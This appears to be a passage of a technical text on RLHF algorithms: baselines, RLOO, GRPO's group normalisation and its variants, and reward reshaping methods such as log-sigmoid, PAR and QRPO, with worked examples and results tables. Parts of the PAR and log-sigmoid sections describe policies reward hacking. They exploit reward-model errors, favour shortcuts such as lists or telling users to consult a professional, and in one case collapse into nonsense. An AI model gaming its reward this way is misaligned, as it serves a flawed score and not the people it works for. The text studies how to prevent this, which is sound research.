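$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = -\,b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\,b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting the same $b$ from every response's score does not change the expected gradient, because the response probabilities sum to one. The proof requires only that $b$ does not depend on the response whose gradient it multiplies, so it may depend on the prompt, earlier batches or other responses.

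Subtracting a baseline can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, and their scores are 104 and 102. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the first response, so the log-probability gradient is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, one sample gives a gradient estimate of either 52 or −51. The average is the correct value, 0.5, but estimating it accurately would take thousands of samples. With a baseline of 103, both responses give an estimate of exactly 0.5. A reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and without a baseline that constant can dominate every update.

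### The leave-one-out baseline

The other responses in the group provide a good baseline at no extra cost. They come from the same policy and the same prompt, and the policy samples them independently of response $k$, so their mean score satisfies the condition in the proof. The advantage is then

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} r_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(r_k - \bar r).$$

The second form follows because the other scores sum to $K\bar r - r_k$. This estimator is called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. For group A (scores 4, 2, 1 and 1), it gives advantages of 2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33. For group B (2.04, 2.02, 2.01 and 2.01), the advantages are a hundredth as large.

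Subtracting the mean of the whole group, including response $k$ itself, breaks the independence condition, but the effect is mild because the result is exactly $(K-1)/K$ times the leave-one-out advantage. The expected gradient keeps its direction and shrinks by a quarter at $K = 4$, or by 1.6% at $K = 64$. Adam largely removes a common factor like this.

A small group gives a noisy baseline. If a prompt's scores have variance $\sigma^2$, the leave-one-out advantage with $K$ responses has variance $\sigma^2 K/(K-1)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ when the baseline is the true mean. The variance is twice as large at $K = 2$, a third larger at $K = 4$ and 7% larger at $K = 16$.

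In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested RLOO with learned reward models on two public preference datasets, TL;DR (summaries) and HH (helpful and harmless dialogue). They compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the final score from each partial response, and uses the prediction as its baseline. They also tested RAFT, which fine-tunes on the highest-scoring of K fresh responses, and REINFORCE with the average of all past scores as its baseline. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers from the datasets.

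| Method | TL;DR win rate | HH win rate, Pythia 6.9B | HH win rate, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, K = 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RAFT, K = 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat the running average in all three columns, but it also sampled more responses per prompt, which may account for part of the gain. The PPO result for Llama looks like a failed run, since its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO. RLOO's averages at $K = 2$ and $K = 4$ are almost equal, at 61.3% and 61.9%.

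Ahmadian and colleagues tested RAFT and RLOO with random noise added to the scores, at standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. The test bears on whether to use score sizes or only ranks. At the two higher noise levels, the true reward fell much more for RAFT than for RLOO. RAFT depends only on which response scores highest, which noise easily changes, while RLOO spreads its weight over all the responses. The noise was independent for each response, so the test doesn't cover errors that a reward model repeats across responses. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimisation, and they reported the win rate at the checkpoint with the highest test reward.

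### Group Relative Policy Optimization

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid the memory and computation that PPO's critic needs. It replaces the critic's prediction with the group mean, and divides the centred score by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^K (r_j - \bar r)^2.$$

Every token in response $k$ gets the same advantage. Writing $|y_k|$ for the number of tokens, the policy maximises

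$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_k|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{k,t}A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{k,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\big] - \beta D_{k,t}\Big\}.$$

Here $\rho_{k,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the response. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away if the program takes several steps on the same responses. Clipping limits that movement. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% if the advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if it is negative. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the token keeps contributing, so the update can still correct it.

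Clipping often matters little in RLHF. In Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs, it affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved performance. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per round of sampling, which leaves the ratio at 1, so clipping had no effect.

The last term is an estimate of the KL divergence. With $u$ as the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one, it is

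$$D = u - \log u - 1,$$

which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Differentiating shows that the term adds $\beta(u-1)$ to the token's weight. At the coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, a token that has become ten times as likely as under the reference policy gets an extra −0.036, and one that has become half as likely gets +0.04. These numbers are small beside an advantage of 1.63, but the advantages in a group sum to zero, while the KL terms consistently pull the policy back.

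In GRPO, the KL penalty is outside the advantage, so dividing by the standard deviation rescales the scores but not the penalty. A group with standard deviation $s$ therefore has an effective KL coefficient of roughly $\beta s$. At $\beta = 0.04$, this is 0.049 for group A and 0.0005 for group B, so the policy is much freer to move away from the reference on group B's prompt, where the scores barely differ.

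The original GRPO used learned scores. *DeepSeekMath* trained a reward model from its own 7-billion-parameter base model, with labels derived from checking answers, and sampled 64 responses per question from a set of about 144,000 questions. It argues that group-relative advantages suit reward models, since these usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. The algorithm itself removes the critic, not the reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model, which is true of later uses in which a program checks the answers.

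*DeepSeekMath* also compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers newly sampled from the policy, which gives every correct answer the same weight and ignores incorrect ones. GRPO did better with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which the paper attributes to GRPO's graded positive and negative weights. However, GRPO took its rewards from a learned model, while the fine-tuning method used an answer check, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

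### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Group A's standard deviation is 1.22 and group B's is 0.0122. After division by these standard deviations, both groups have advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. GRPO therefore weights B's near-tie as heavily as A's much clearer preference.

The squared advantages in a group always sum to K, unless all the scores are equal. Each prompt therefore gets the same total weight, whether its scores reflect clear differences or noise. If four responses are equally good and their scores differ only through small errors, dividing by the standard deviation turns those errors into a full-sized update. Random errors tend to cancel over many prompts, but a consistent error, such as a slight bias towards the longer of two equally good answers, adds up. With centring alone, that bias would have little effect whenever it changed the score only slightly.

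The problem probably grows during training. As the policy improves, its responses to a given prompt often become more alike and their scores move closer together. Centred scores then shrink, which weakens the updates. Standardised scores keep the same overall size unless the raw scores are exactly equal, so a growing share of each update may come from differences too small for the reward model to measure reliably.

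Division also limits what a single extreme score can do. If response $k$ lies a distance $d$ above the mean, the others must together lie $d$ below it. Their squared distances sum to at least $d^2/(K-1)$, when they share the shortfall equally. The variance is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{K-1}\Big) = \frac{d^2}{K-1},$$

so no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{K-1}$ in size. The limit is 1.73 for four responses, 2.65 for eight and 7.94 for the 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Some programs divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$ when they compute the variance, which lowers the limit slightly.

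This limit doesn't correct a wrong score. If the reward model mistakenly gives the third response in group A a score of 100 instead of 1, that response gets the maximum push of 1.73. The push on the true best response falls from 1.63 to −0.54, because the mean is now far above its score. Plain centring would give the two responses 73.25 and −22.75. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the error from swamping the training signal from other prompts in the batch, but the wrongly scored response still gets the largest push in its own group.

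### What GRPO optimises

Once the divisor depends on the sampled scores, the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected score. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), Vojnovic and Yun work out what it follows instead. In their simplest case, each group has two responses whose scores differ by $g$. The centred scores are $\pm g/2$ and the standard deviation is $|g|/2$, so the higher-scoring response always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the size of the gap.

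Now suppose the policy chooses between two answers, $a$ and $b$, and let $\gamma$ be the probability that $a$ outscores $b$ minus the probability that $b$ outscores $a$. Vojnovic and Yun show that training settles where

$$\gamma = \beta\,\frac{\pi(a) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)\,(1-\pi(a))}.$$

The right-hand side is $\beta$ times the derivative of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The standard objective penalises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

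Compared with the standard objective, GRPO can favour the higher-scoring answer much more strongly when the gap in scores is tiny, and slightly less strongly when it is large. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta = 0.04$ and a reward model whose score for each answer is fixed. If $a$ scores 0.02 more than $b$, the standard objective gives $a$ a probability of 62%. If it scores 2 more, the probability is practically 100%. GRPO with groups of two gives 98% in both cases, because $\gamma$ is 1 whenever $a$ always scores higher than $b$.

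Rewarding only the sign of the score gap can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a plain style of answer always scores 1, while a more ambitious style scores 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The ambitious style averages 4, so centring alone favours it. But it loses 60% of its comparisons with the plain style, so GRPO with groups of two favours the plain one. GRPO therefore gives up a large improvement if the scores of 10 are accurate, but avoids exploiting them if they are errors triggered by the ambitious style. Larger groups keep some information about the sizes of the gaps, so this exact result applies only at $K = 2$.

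### Batch-wide deviation and no division

Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, drops the division by the standard deviation. According to *DRA-GRPO* (2025), it also removes the factor $1/|y_k|$, which averages the loss over each response's tokens. With that factor, an advantage of −0.82 puts ten times as much downward weight on each token in a 100-token answer as in a 1,000-token answer, so the policy gets a weaker signal against long bad answers. Without either term, the weights are the centred scores, which are 2, 0, −1 and −1 for group A and a hundredth of those values for group B.

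In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) normalise over the whole batch instead. They argue that normalising within a prompt gives inaccurate advantages and encourages overfitting, and that it is biased because each response's own score affects the divisor. Each score also affects a batch-wide divisor, but one score barely changes the standard deviation of a thousand scores, so the bias vanishes as the batch grows.

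In the simplest version, the program subtracts the batch mean from each score and divides by the batch standard deviation. This works less well with learned scores, because the reward model can add a different arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose the constant for group B's prompt is 5 higher, so that B scores 7.04, 7.02, 7.01 and 7.01. In a batch of just these two groups, the mean is 4.51. All of group A's weights are then negative, including −0.19 for its best response, and all of group B's are about 0.95. Pushes that affect all of a prompt's responses equally still cancel on average over many samples, so the main harm is extra noise. The problem is smaller with checked answers, since a score of 1 means the same thing for every prompt.

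Subtracting the group mean and dividing by a batch-wide deviation avoids this. If the deviation is computed from the centred scores of both groups together, it is 0.87. Group A's scores become 2.31, 0, −1.15 and −1.15, and group B's become 0.02, 0, −0.01 and −0.01. The scores keep the same relative sizes as under plain centring, so differences between near-tied responses stay small. If the deviation is computed from the uncentred scores, differences between the prompts' arbitrary constants enlarge the divisor. Because every prompt in a batch has the same divisor, dividing by it mostly adjusts the learning rate automatically, and Adam already makes a similar adjustment.

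### Evidence from training runs

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared these choices on mathematics problems with checked answers. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts per round, and tested the results on six mathematics benchmarks. On an easy training set, not dividing by the standard deviation made training more stable and improved accuracy. Because the policy soon answered nearly every question correctly, the standard deviation fell, and dividing by it inflated the updates. On a hard training set, the standard deviation stayed high and leaving out the division made little difference.

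That experiment removed division by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so it does not directly test GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group. The difference matters when scores are 0 or 1. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies the centred scores by 2 to 3. The batch-wide standard deviation can be much lower when most groups are entirely correct. At 95% accuracy it is 0.22, so dividing by it multiplies the centred scores by 4.6.

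Learned scores have no such lower limit, even within a group. Division scales group B's centred scores by 82 and group A's by 0.82. Liu and colleagues describe the harm done when a tiny divisor magnifies small differences. The risk of this is therefore greater when GRPO uses a reward model than when it uses checked answers.

In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues kept the group mean and changed only the divisor. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch worked better than dividing by the group's own for both sizes of base model. They attribute this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. Another reason may be that dividing by the group's own deviation gives extra weight to groups with only one right or one wrong answer, so prompts are not treated equally. Liu and colleagues present both comparisons as smoothed training curves, which makes the size of the advantage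 hard to judge.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a test with graded scores in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. Their reward, which lies between 0 and 1, combines a language model's ratings against a list of criteria, the same model's overall rating, and the results of programs that check explicit requirements such as length. They did not use a trained reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy once with GRPO's standardised advantages and once with centred scores multiplied by a fixed 6.

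The two runs were similar at first. Later, the run without division improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in the training reward and on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The timing fits the expectation that division does more harm as scores within a group converge. Weng and colleagues illustrate the reason with two groups of rewards, (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.45, 0.5, 0.55). Standardising gives the top response in each group an advantage of 1.22, while their rule gives 3 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

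They used Adam, which makes the choice of 6 less important, so the comparison mainly tests how much weight the two rules give to each prompt. But they describe the comparison as a diagnostic. It used a different judge model from their main experiments and covered only one policy. A higher training reward is also weak evidence of better answers, because training optimises that reward directly. The IFEval result is more informative, although it covers only one kind of quality. Weng and colleagues think division is often reasonable when rewards only record a pass or a fail.

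### Groups with identical scores

Scoring responses by checking their answers raises another problem, because the responses to a prompt are often all right or all wrong. Their centred scores are then zero, and the group provides no training signal. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine groups that contain both right and wrong answers in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*.

If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time and samples eight answers per group, every answer is wrong in 43% of groups. In the other 57%, the group mean averages 0.176, while the true success rate is 0.1. The baseline is therefore too high, and the advantages are too low by 0.076 on average. For a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, the same error appears with the opposite sign. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens at every success rate except 50%, and that the error close to 50% shrinks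 quickly as the group grows. They also prove that correct answers to hard problems get too small a positive advantage on average, and that incorrect answers to easy problems get too small a penalty.

The proof concerns the advantages in the remaining groups and does not imply that centred updates point in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues note that the group mean is unbiased when all groups are included. The missing groups would have contributed zero gradient, so leaving them out cannot change the expected sum of the gradients. Sampling new prompts to refill the batch doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient, because a hard prompt passes the filter less often but has an average gradient that is larger by the same factor when it does.

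Most of the shortfall for correct answers to hard problems also has a simpler cause, which is that the mean includes the response's own score. This multiplies the average value for a correct answer by $(K-1)/K$, which in the example is 7/8 and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.79. The leave-one-out baseline removes this factor.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to continuous scores between 0 and 1, provided the program keeps only groups in which at least two scores differ by more than a threshold. They can prove the direction of the error only when the average score is very close to 0 or 1. A reward model almost never gives different responses identical scores, so the error rarely arises with learned scores unless the developer discards groups whose scores are nearly tied. Yang and colleagues also show that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error for correct answers.

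Their remedy tracks the policy's recent success rate and uses it to give more weight to hard problems and less to easy ones. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The extra weight on hard problems could explain that improvement even if the original updates had no harmful bias.

### The case for dividing

Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores is useful if their spread is a poor guide to how much the responses differ in quality. Suppose a reward model's scores spread over 5 points for programming answers and 0.2 for poems, only because annotators agreed more about the programs. If the scores are only centred, programming gets about 25 times as much weight per prompt. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation keeps that ratio, since it divides both sets of scores by the same number. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation removes the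 difference. It also lets a developer switch to a reward model with more widely spread scores without adjusting the KL coefficient.

For checked answers in a large group, the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy answers correctly. Dividing the gradient of $p$ by this standard deviation gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO maximises this function instead of $p$. A given improvement gets 2.3 times as much weight at a success rate of 5% or 95% as at 50%, which gives extra weight both to rare correct answers and to removing the last few errors.

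*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites another argument, that dividing by the standard deviation adapts the step to the local curvature of the objective. This is plausible because the length of a prompt's expected gradient is at most the standard deviation of its scores times a factor that depends only on the policy, so the division removes one source of unequal step sizes between prompts. The step size is still not evidence of whether the reward model ranked the responses correctly.

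Group size affects how well group-relative scoring works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other RLHF methods, because the advantage depends entirely on the comparison with the group. The mean and deviation are fairly stable estimates with 64 responses, but with two, only the order of the scores affects the advantage.

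A compromise is to add a constant to the divisor. Programs usually add a very small one to avoid dividing by zero, but a larger one would also limit how much division magnifies near-ties. With a constant of 0.1, the top response gets 1.51 in group A and 0.18 in group B. The developer has to choose the constant in the reward model's units, ideally based on the score gap below which the model's preferences no longer match those of annotators. The results then depend partly on the reward model's scale, which removes some of the advantage of division.

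Plain centring, or centring with a batch-wide divisor, seems the better default when a reward model's scores mean similar things across prompts. Group-level division is easier to justify when the spread varies for reasons unrelated to quality, and when groups are large and near-ties are rare. The published comparisons support the first judgement only indirectly, because neither Liu and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues used a trained reward model.

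The table compares the rules on group A and four altered versions of it. The softmax row shows InfoNCA's starting weights at a temperature of 1, and the last row uses the centred scores of both groups in a two-prompt batch. In the final column, the reward model mistakenly gives the third response a score of 10 instead of 1.

| Weights | Group A | 5 added to every score | Every score in the batch multiplied by 10 | Near-tie (group B) | One score wrongly raised to 10 |
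|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 9, 7, 6, 6 | 40, 20, 10, 10 | 2.04, 2.02, 2.01, 2.01 | 4, 2, 10, 1 |
| Centred | 2, 0, −1, −1 | unchanged | 20, 0, −10, −10 | 0.02, 0, −0.01, −0.01 | −0.25, −2.25, 5.75, −3.25 |
| Standardised within the group | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | unchanged | unchanged | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 | −0.07, −0.64, 1.65, −0.93 |
| Softmax, minus 1/K | 0.56, −0.14, −0.21, −0.21 | unchanged | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.005, 0.000, −0.0025, −0.0025 | −0.25, −0.25, 0.75, −0.25 |
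| Centred, divided by the batch deviation | 2.31, 0, −1.15, −1.15 | unchanged | unchanged | 0.02, 0, −0.01, −0.01 | −0.10, −0.91, 2.33, −1.32 |

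## Reshaping scores and combining several rewards

Centring gives four poor responses and four excellent ones the same weights if the gaps between their scores are the same. But gaps between very high scores may be less reliable, because the reward model was often trained on few comparable responses. A developer can allow for this by applying a function to each score before computing the advantages. Most such functions preserve the order of the scores, so they don't affect best-of-n, but they change how much reward the policy gains from each additional point of the original score.

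### Clipping and reference responses

The simplest function is a ceiling. With a ceiling of 5, scores of 6 and 9 both become 5, so training does not favour the second response over the first. Choosing the ceiling is difficult because a reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A ceiling of 5 might affect every response to one prompt and none to another. Some programs instead set limits from the running mean and standard deviation of recent scores, but those limits rise as the policy's scores rise.

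Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt solves the first problem, because both scores include the same constant. For every prompt, a result of zero then means that the response is as good as the reference. The subtraction alone doesn't change the optimal policy, since it shifts all of a prompt's scores equally, but it gives a nonlinear function a meaningful starting point. The group's mean can't do this because it changes with the policy, whereas the score of a fixed reference response doesn't.

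### The log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a function from a definition of the goal. They count a response as good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response, and they want the policy to produce what the reference policy would produce when its response is good. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. If training uses some reward $u$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the two match when $u$ is the logarithm of $P(\text{good})$, which the Bradley–Terry formula supplies:

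$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

The slope of this function at a given score is the probability that the reference response would still win. The next table shows how much one more point adds at several starting scores. It includes the plain sigmoid, which another method uses.

| Score minus reference score | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
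| Log-sigmoid | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Wang and colleagues give an example of two responses that beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so at $\beta = 1$ training on the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten. Training on the log-sigmoid of the scores raises that relative probability by only 1%. A reward model probably can't tell two such responses apart reliably, so the smaller change is safer.

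The function also shifts training effort from prompts the policy already handles well to prompts it handles badly. If two responses score 6 and 8 above the reference, their centred weights shrink from ±1 to ±0.001, but if they score 3 and 1 below it, the weights shrink only to ±0.87. Because the function is concave, it also penalises variability. With a reference score of 1, the plain style from the earlier example (always 1) averages −0.69 after the transformation and the ambitious style (10 in 40% of cases, otherwise 0) averages −0.79, so the plain style ranks higher despite its lower raw average.

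Wang and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model. They trained separate 220-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference response was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for the prompt. Training on the transformed scores gave higher win rates at every KL divergence they compared, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. The policies also made less use of two shortcuts that raise the score: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The larger reward model may share some of the smaller models' errors because it was trained on the same preference data, but the prompted judge was not trained on that data.

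Neither step of the transformation improved results on its own. Subtracting the reference score left the results unchanged, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores made the results worse, because a cut-off at zero corresponds to a different quality level for each prompt.

### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the win probability itself instead of its logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples $M$ responses from the reference policy for each prompt and sets the reward to

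$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_m)\big).$$

This is the reward model's estimate of how often the response would beat one from the reference policy, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

They base the design on two principles. First, the reward should be bounded, because PPO's critic learns to predict the final reward, and very large rewards make its target noisy and the resulting advantages erratic. Second, the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so its centred scores start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

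Fu and colleagues also claim to prove that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradients of any such function. The proof requires the sigmoid to have the smallest mean square among increasing functions that run from 0 to 1 and equal one half at zero. This is false, because a function that matches the sigmoid below zero and rises more slowly above zero has a smaller mean square. The case for the sigmoid therefore depends on the experiments.

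The bound itself restricts the policy very little. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the KL coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, it guarantees only that the optimal policy lies within 200 nats of the reference policy. The levelling-off probably matters more, because once a higher score adds almost nothing to the reward, even a weak KL penalty outweighs the gain.

The experiments used Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, trained on UltraFeedback and on the helpfulness part of the HH dialogues. The reward models agreed with about 70% of held-out preference labels. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with four other ways of reshaping scores:

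- standardising with the running mean and standard deviation
- clipping to within one running standard deviation of the running mean
- min–max scaling, which maps the running lowest and highest scores to 0 and 1
- the log-sigmoid

They also tested three changes to the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates a length score from the quality score, and the third penalises large scores during reward-model training. The table gives results for Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback. The win rates are length-corrected and measured on AlpacaEval 2 against the fine-tuned starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

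| Method | Win rate after one epoch | MT-bench after one epoch | Win rate at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped scores | 0.1% | 1.93 | 70.5% |
| Running standardisation | 0.0% | 1.51 | 69.9% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 1.26 | 70.6% |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 69.4% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 | 70.0% |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 1.36 | 69.0% |
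| Penalty on large scores | 0.0% | 1.45 | 69.4% |

The policy trained on unshaped scores collapsed. By the end of training, it answered a request for help with a presentation on chip design with ornate nonsense about cosmic threads and celestial gardens. The policy trained with PAR did not collapse, and it finished 3.8 points ahead of min–max scaling, or 4.4 points ahead without the length correction. Fu and colleagues state a larger lead, of at least 5 points, in their abstract.

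At their best checkpoints, however, all the methods were within about three points of each other. PAR kept the policy from getting worse but didn't raise its peak, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who can measure quality reliably during training could get much the same result by stopping before quality falls.

Part of the benefit may also come from a stronger KL penalty. Min–max scaling is linear, but it divides the scores by the widest range seen so far, which makes the penalty larger relative to the scores. The sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25, so PAR makes the penalty at least four times as strong relative to the score. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 without reshaping the scores also improved the win rate. But PAR had a higher win rate than that run at a similar proxy reward, so the stronger penalty does not explain all of the benefit.

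The log-sigmoid did worse here than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. Far above the reference, it levels off at the same rate as the sigmoid, but Fu and colleagues set its reference at the 85th percentile, so it began to level off at a higher score. Wang and colleagues also tried many KL coefficients and compared policies at equal divergence. Fu and colleagues used a fixed coefficient of 0.005, which was probably too weak for the log-sigmoid.

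Several variations support the two principles. PAR worked about as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten, but much worse with none. With a sigmoid that rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly, the model learned more slowly and later over-optimised. When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second epoch, the win rate held up under PAR but not under min–max scaling or WARM. For Llama3-8B on the HH data, however, PAR only delayed over-optimisation. The win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000 and then fell.

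### Reshaping before group normalisation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can undo much of a transformation applied to the scores. It exactly cancels linear changes such as min–max scaling. A sigmoid still changes the relative gaps between scores within a group, but the division removes its effect on the overall size of those gaps.

Suppose the reference response to group A's prompt scores 1. The sigmoid turns the scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1 into 0.95, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.50, and centring gives weights of 0.28, 0.06, −0.17 and −0.17. If training later raises all four scores by 5, the transformed scores are all above 0.99 and the centred weights are 0.004, 0.002, −0.003 and −0.003, so the prompt has almost no influence, as intended. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these small weights into 1.35, 0.57, −0.96 and −0.96, which restores the prompt's full influence. With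 two responses per group, this division removes any effect of an order-preserving function.

A bounded reward therefore works better with plain centring, where the influence of the scores shrinks until the KL penalty outweighs it. Fu and colleagues' GRPO results are consistent with this, since PAR did only slightly better than unshaped scores. They report no over-optimisation under GRPO, because the proxy reward fell along with the win rate late in training. They attribute the lack of over-optimisation to GRPO's normalisation, but they tested it with only one model and dataset.

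### Ranks among reference samples

A transformation can also discard the sizes of the scores and keep only their order. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, define a response's quantile reward as the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher:

$$R_q(x,y) = P_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big).$$

Their method, QRPO, estimates this share from a few sampled responses to each prompt. If those samples have group A's scores, a new response that scores 3 gets 0.75, and one that scores 4 or more gets 1.

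Ranks make a difficult calculation easy. DPO and InfoNCA avoid calculating $Z(x)$ by comparing responses to the same prompt. Estimating $Z(x)$ from raw scores is hopeless when rare high scores dominate it. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that it would take about $10^{40}$ samples. The quantile rewards of the reference policy's own responses, however, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if ties are negligible, so for every prompt

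$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

With $Z$ known, the loss can use one response at a time:

$$\Big(R_q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

At the start of training, the last term is zero, so a response becomes more likely only if its quantile reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$. This threshold is 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.95 at $\beta = 0.01$. Like NCA, the loss fixes the level of the implicit rewards as well as the gaps between them.

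The formula for $Z$ also limits how far a high score can move the optimal policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes no response more than about ten times as likely as the reference policy does, whatever the score, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.3 nats. These figures are the same for every prompt and reward model, so the developer doesn't have to adjust $\beta$ to the scale of the scores. Matrenok and colleagues describe the result as close to best-of-n with $n = 1/\beta + 1$, which is 11 for $\beta = 0.1$.

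Ranks exaggerate near-ties, as standard-deviation normalisation does. If the reference samples have group B's scores, a response that scores 2.04 gets 1 and one that scores 2.01 gets 0.5, although their scores differ by only 0.03. Quantile rewards also become less informative as the policy improves, because every response that beats all the reference samples gets 1. This removes the incentive to chase extreme scores but also hides real improvements. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training.

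They compared QRPO with three other losses on stored responses, using a learned reward model called ArmoRM. REBEL fits gaps between implicit rewards to gaps between scores, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for length. The results are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Loss | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
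|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

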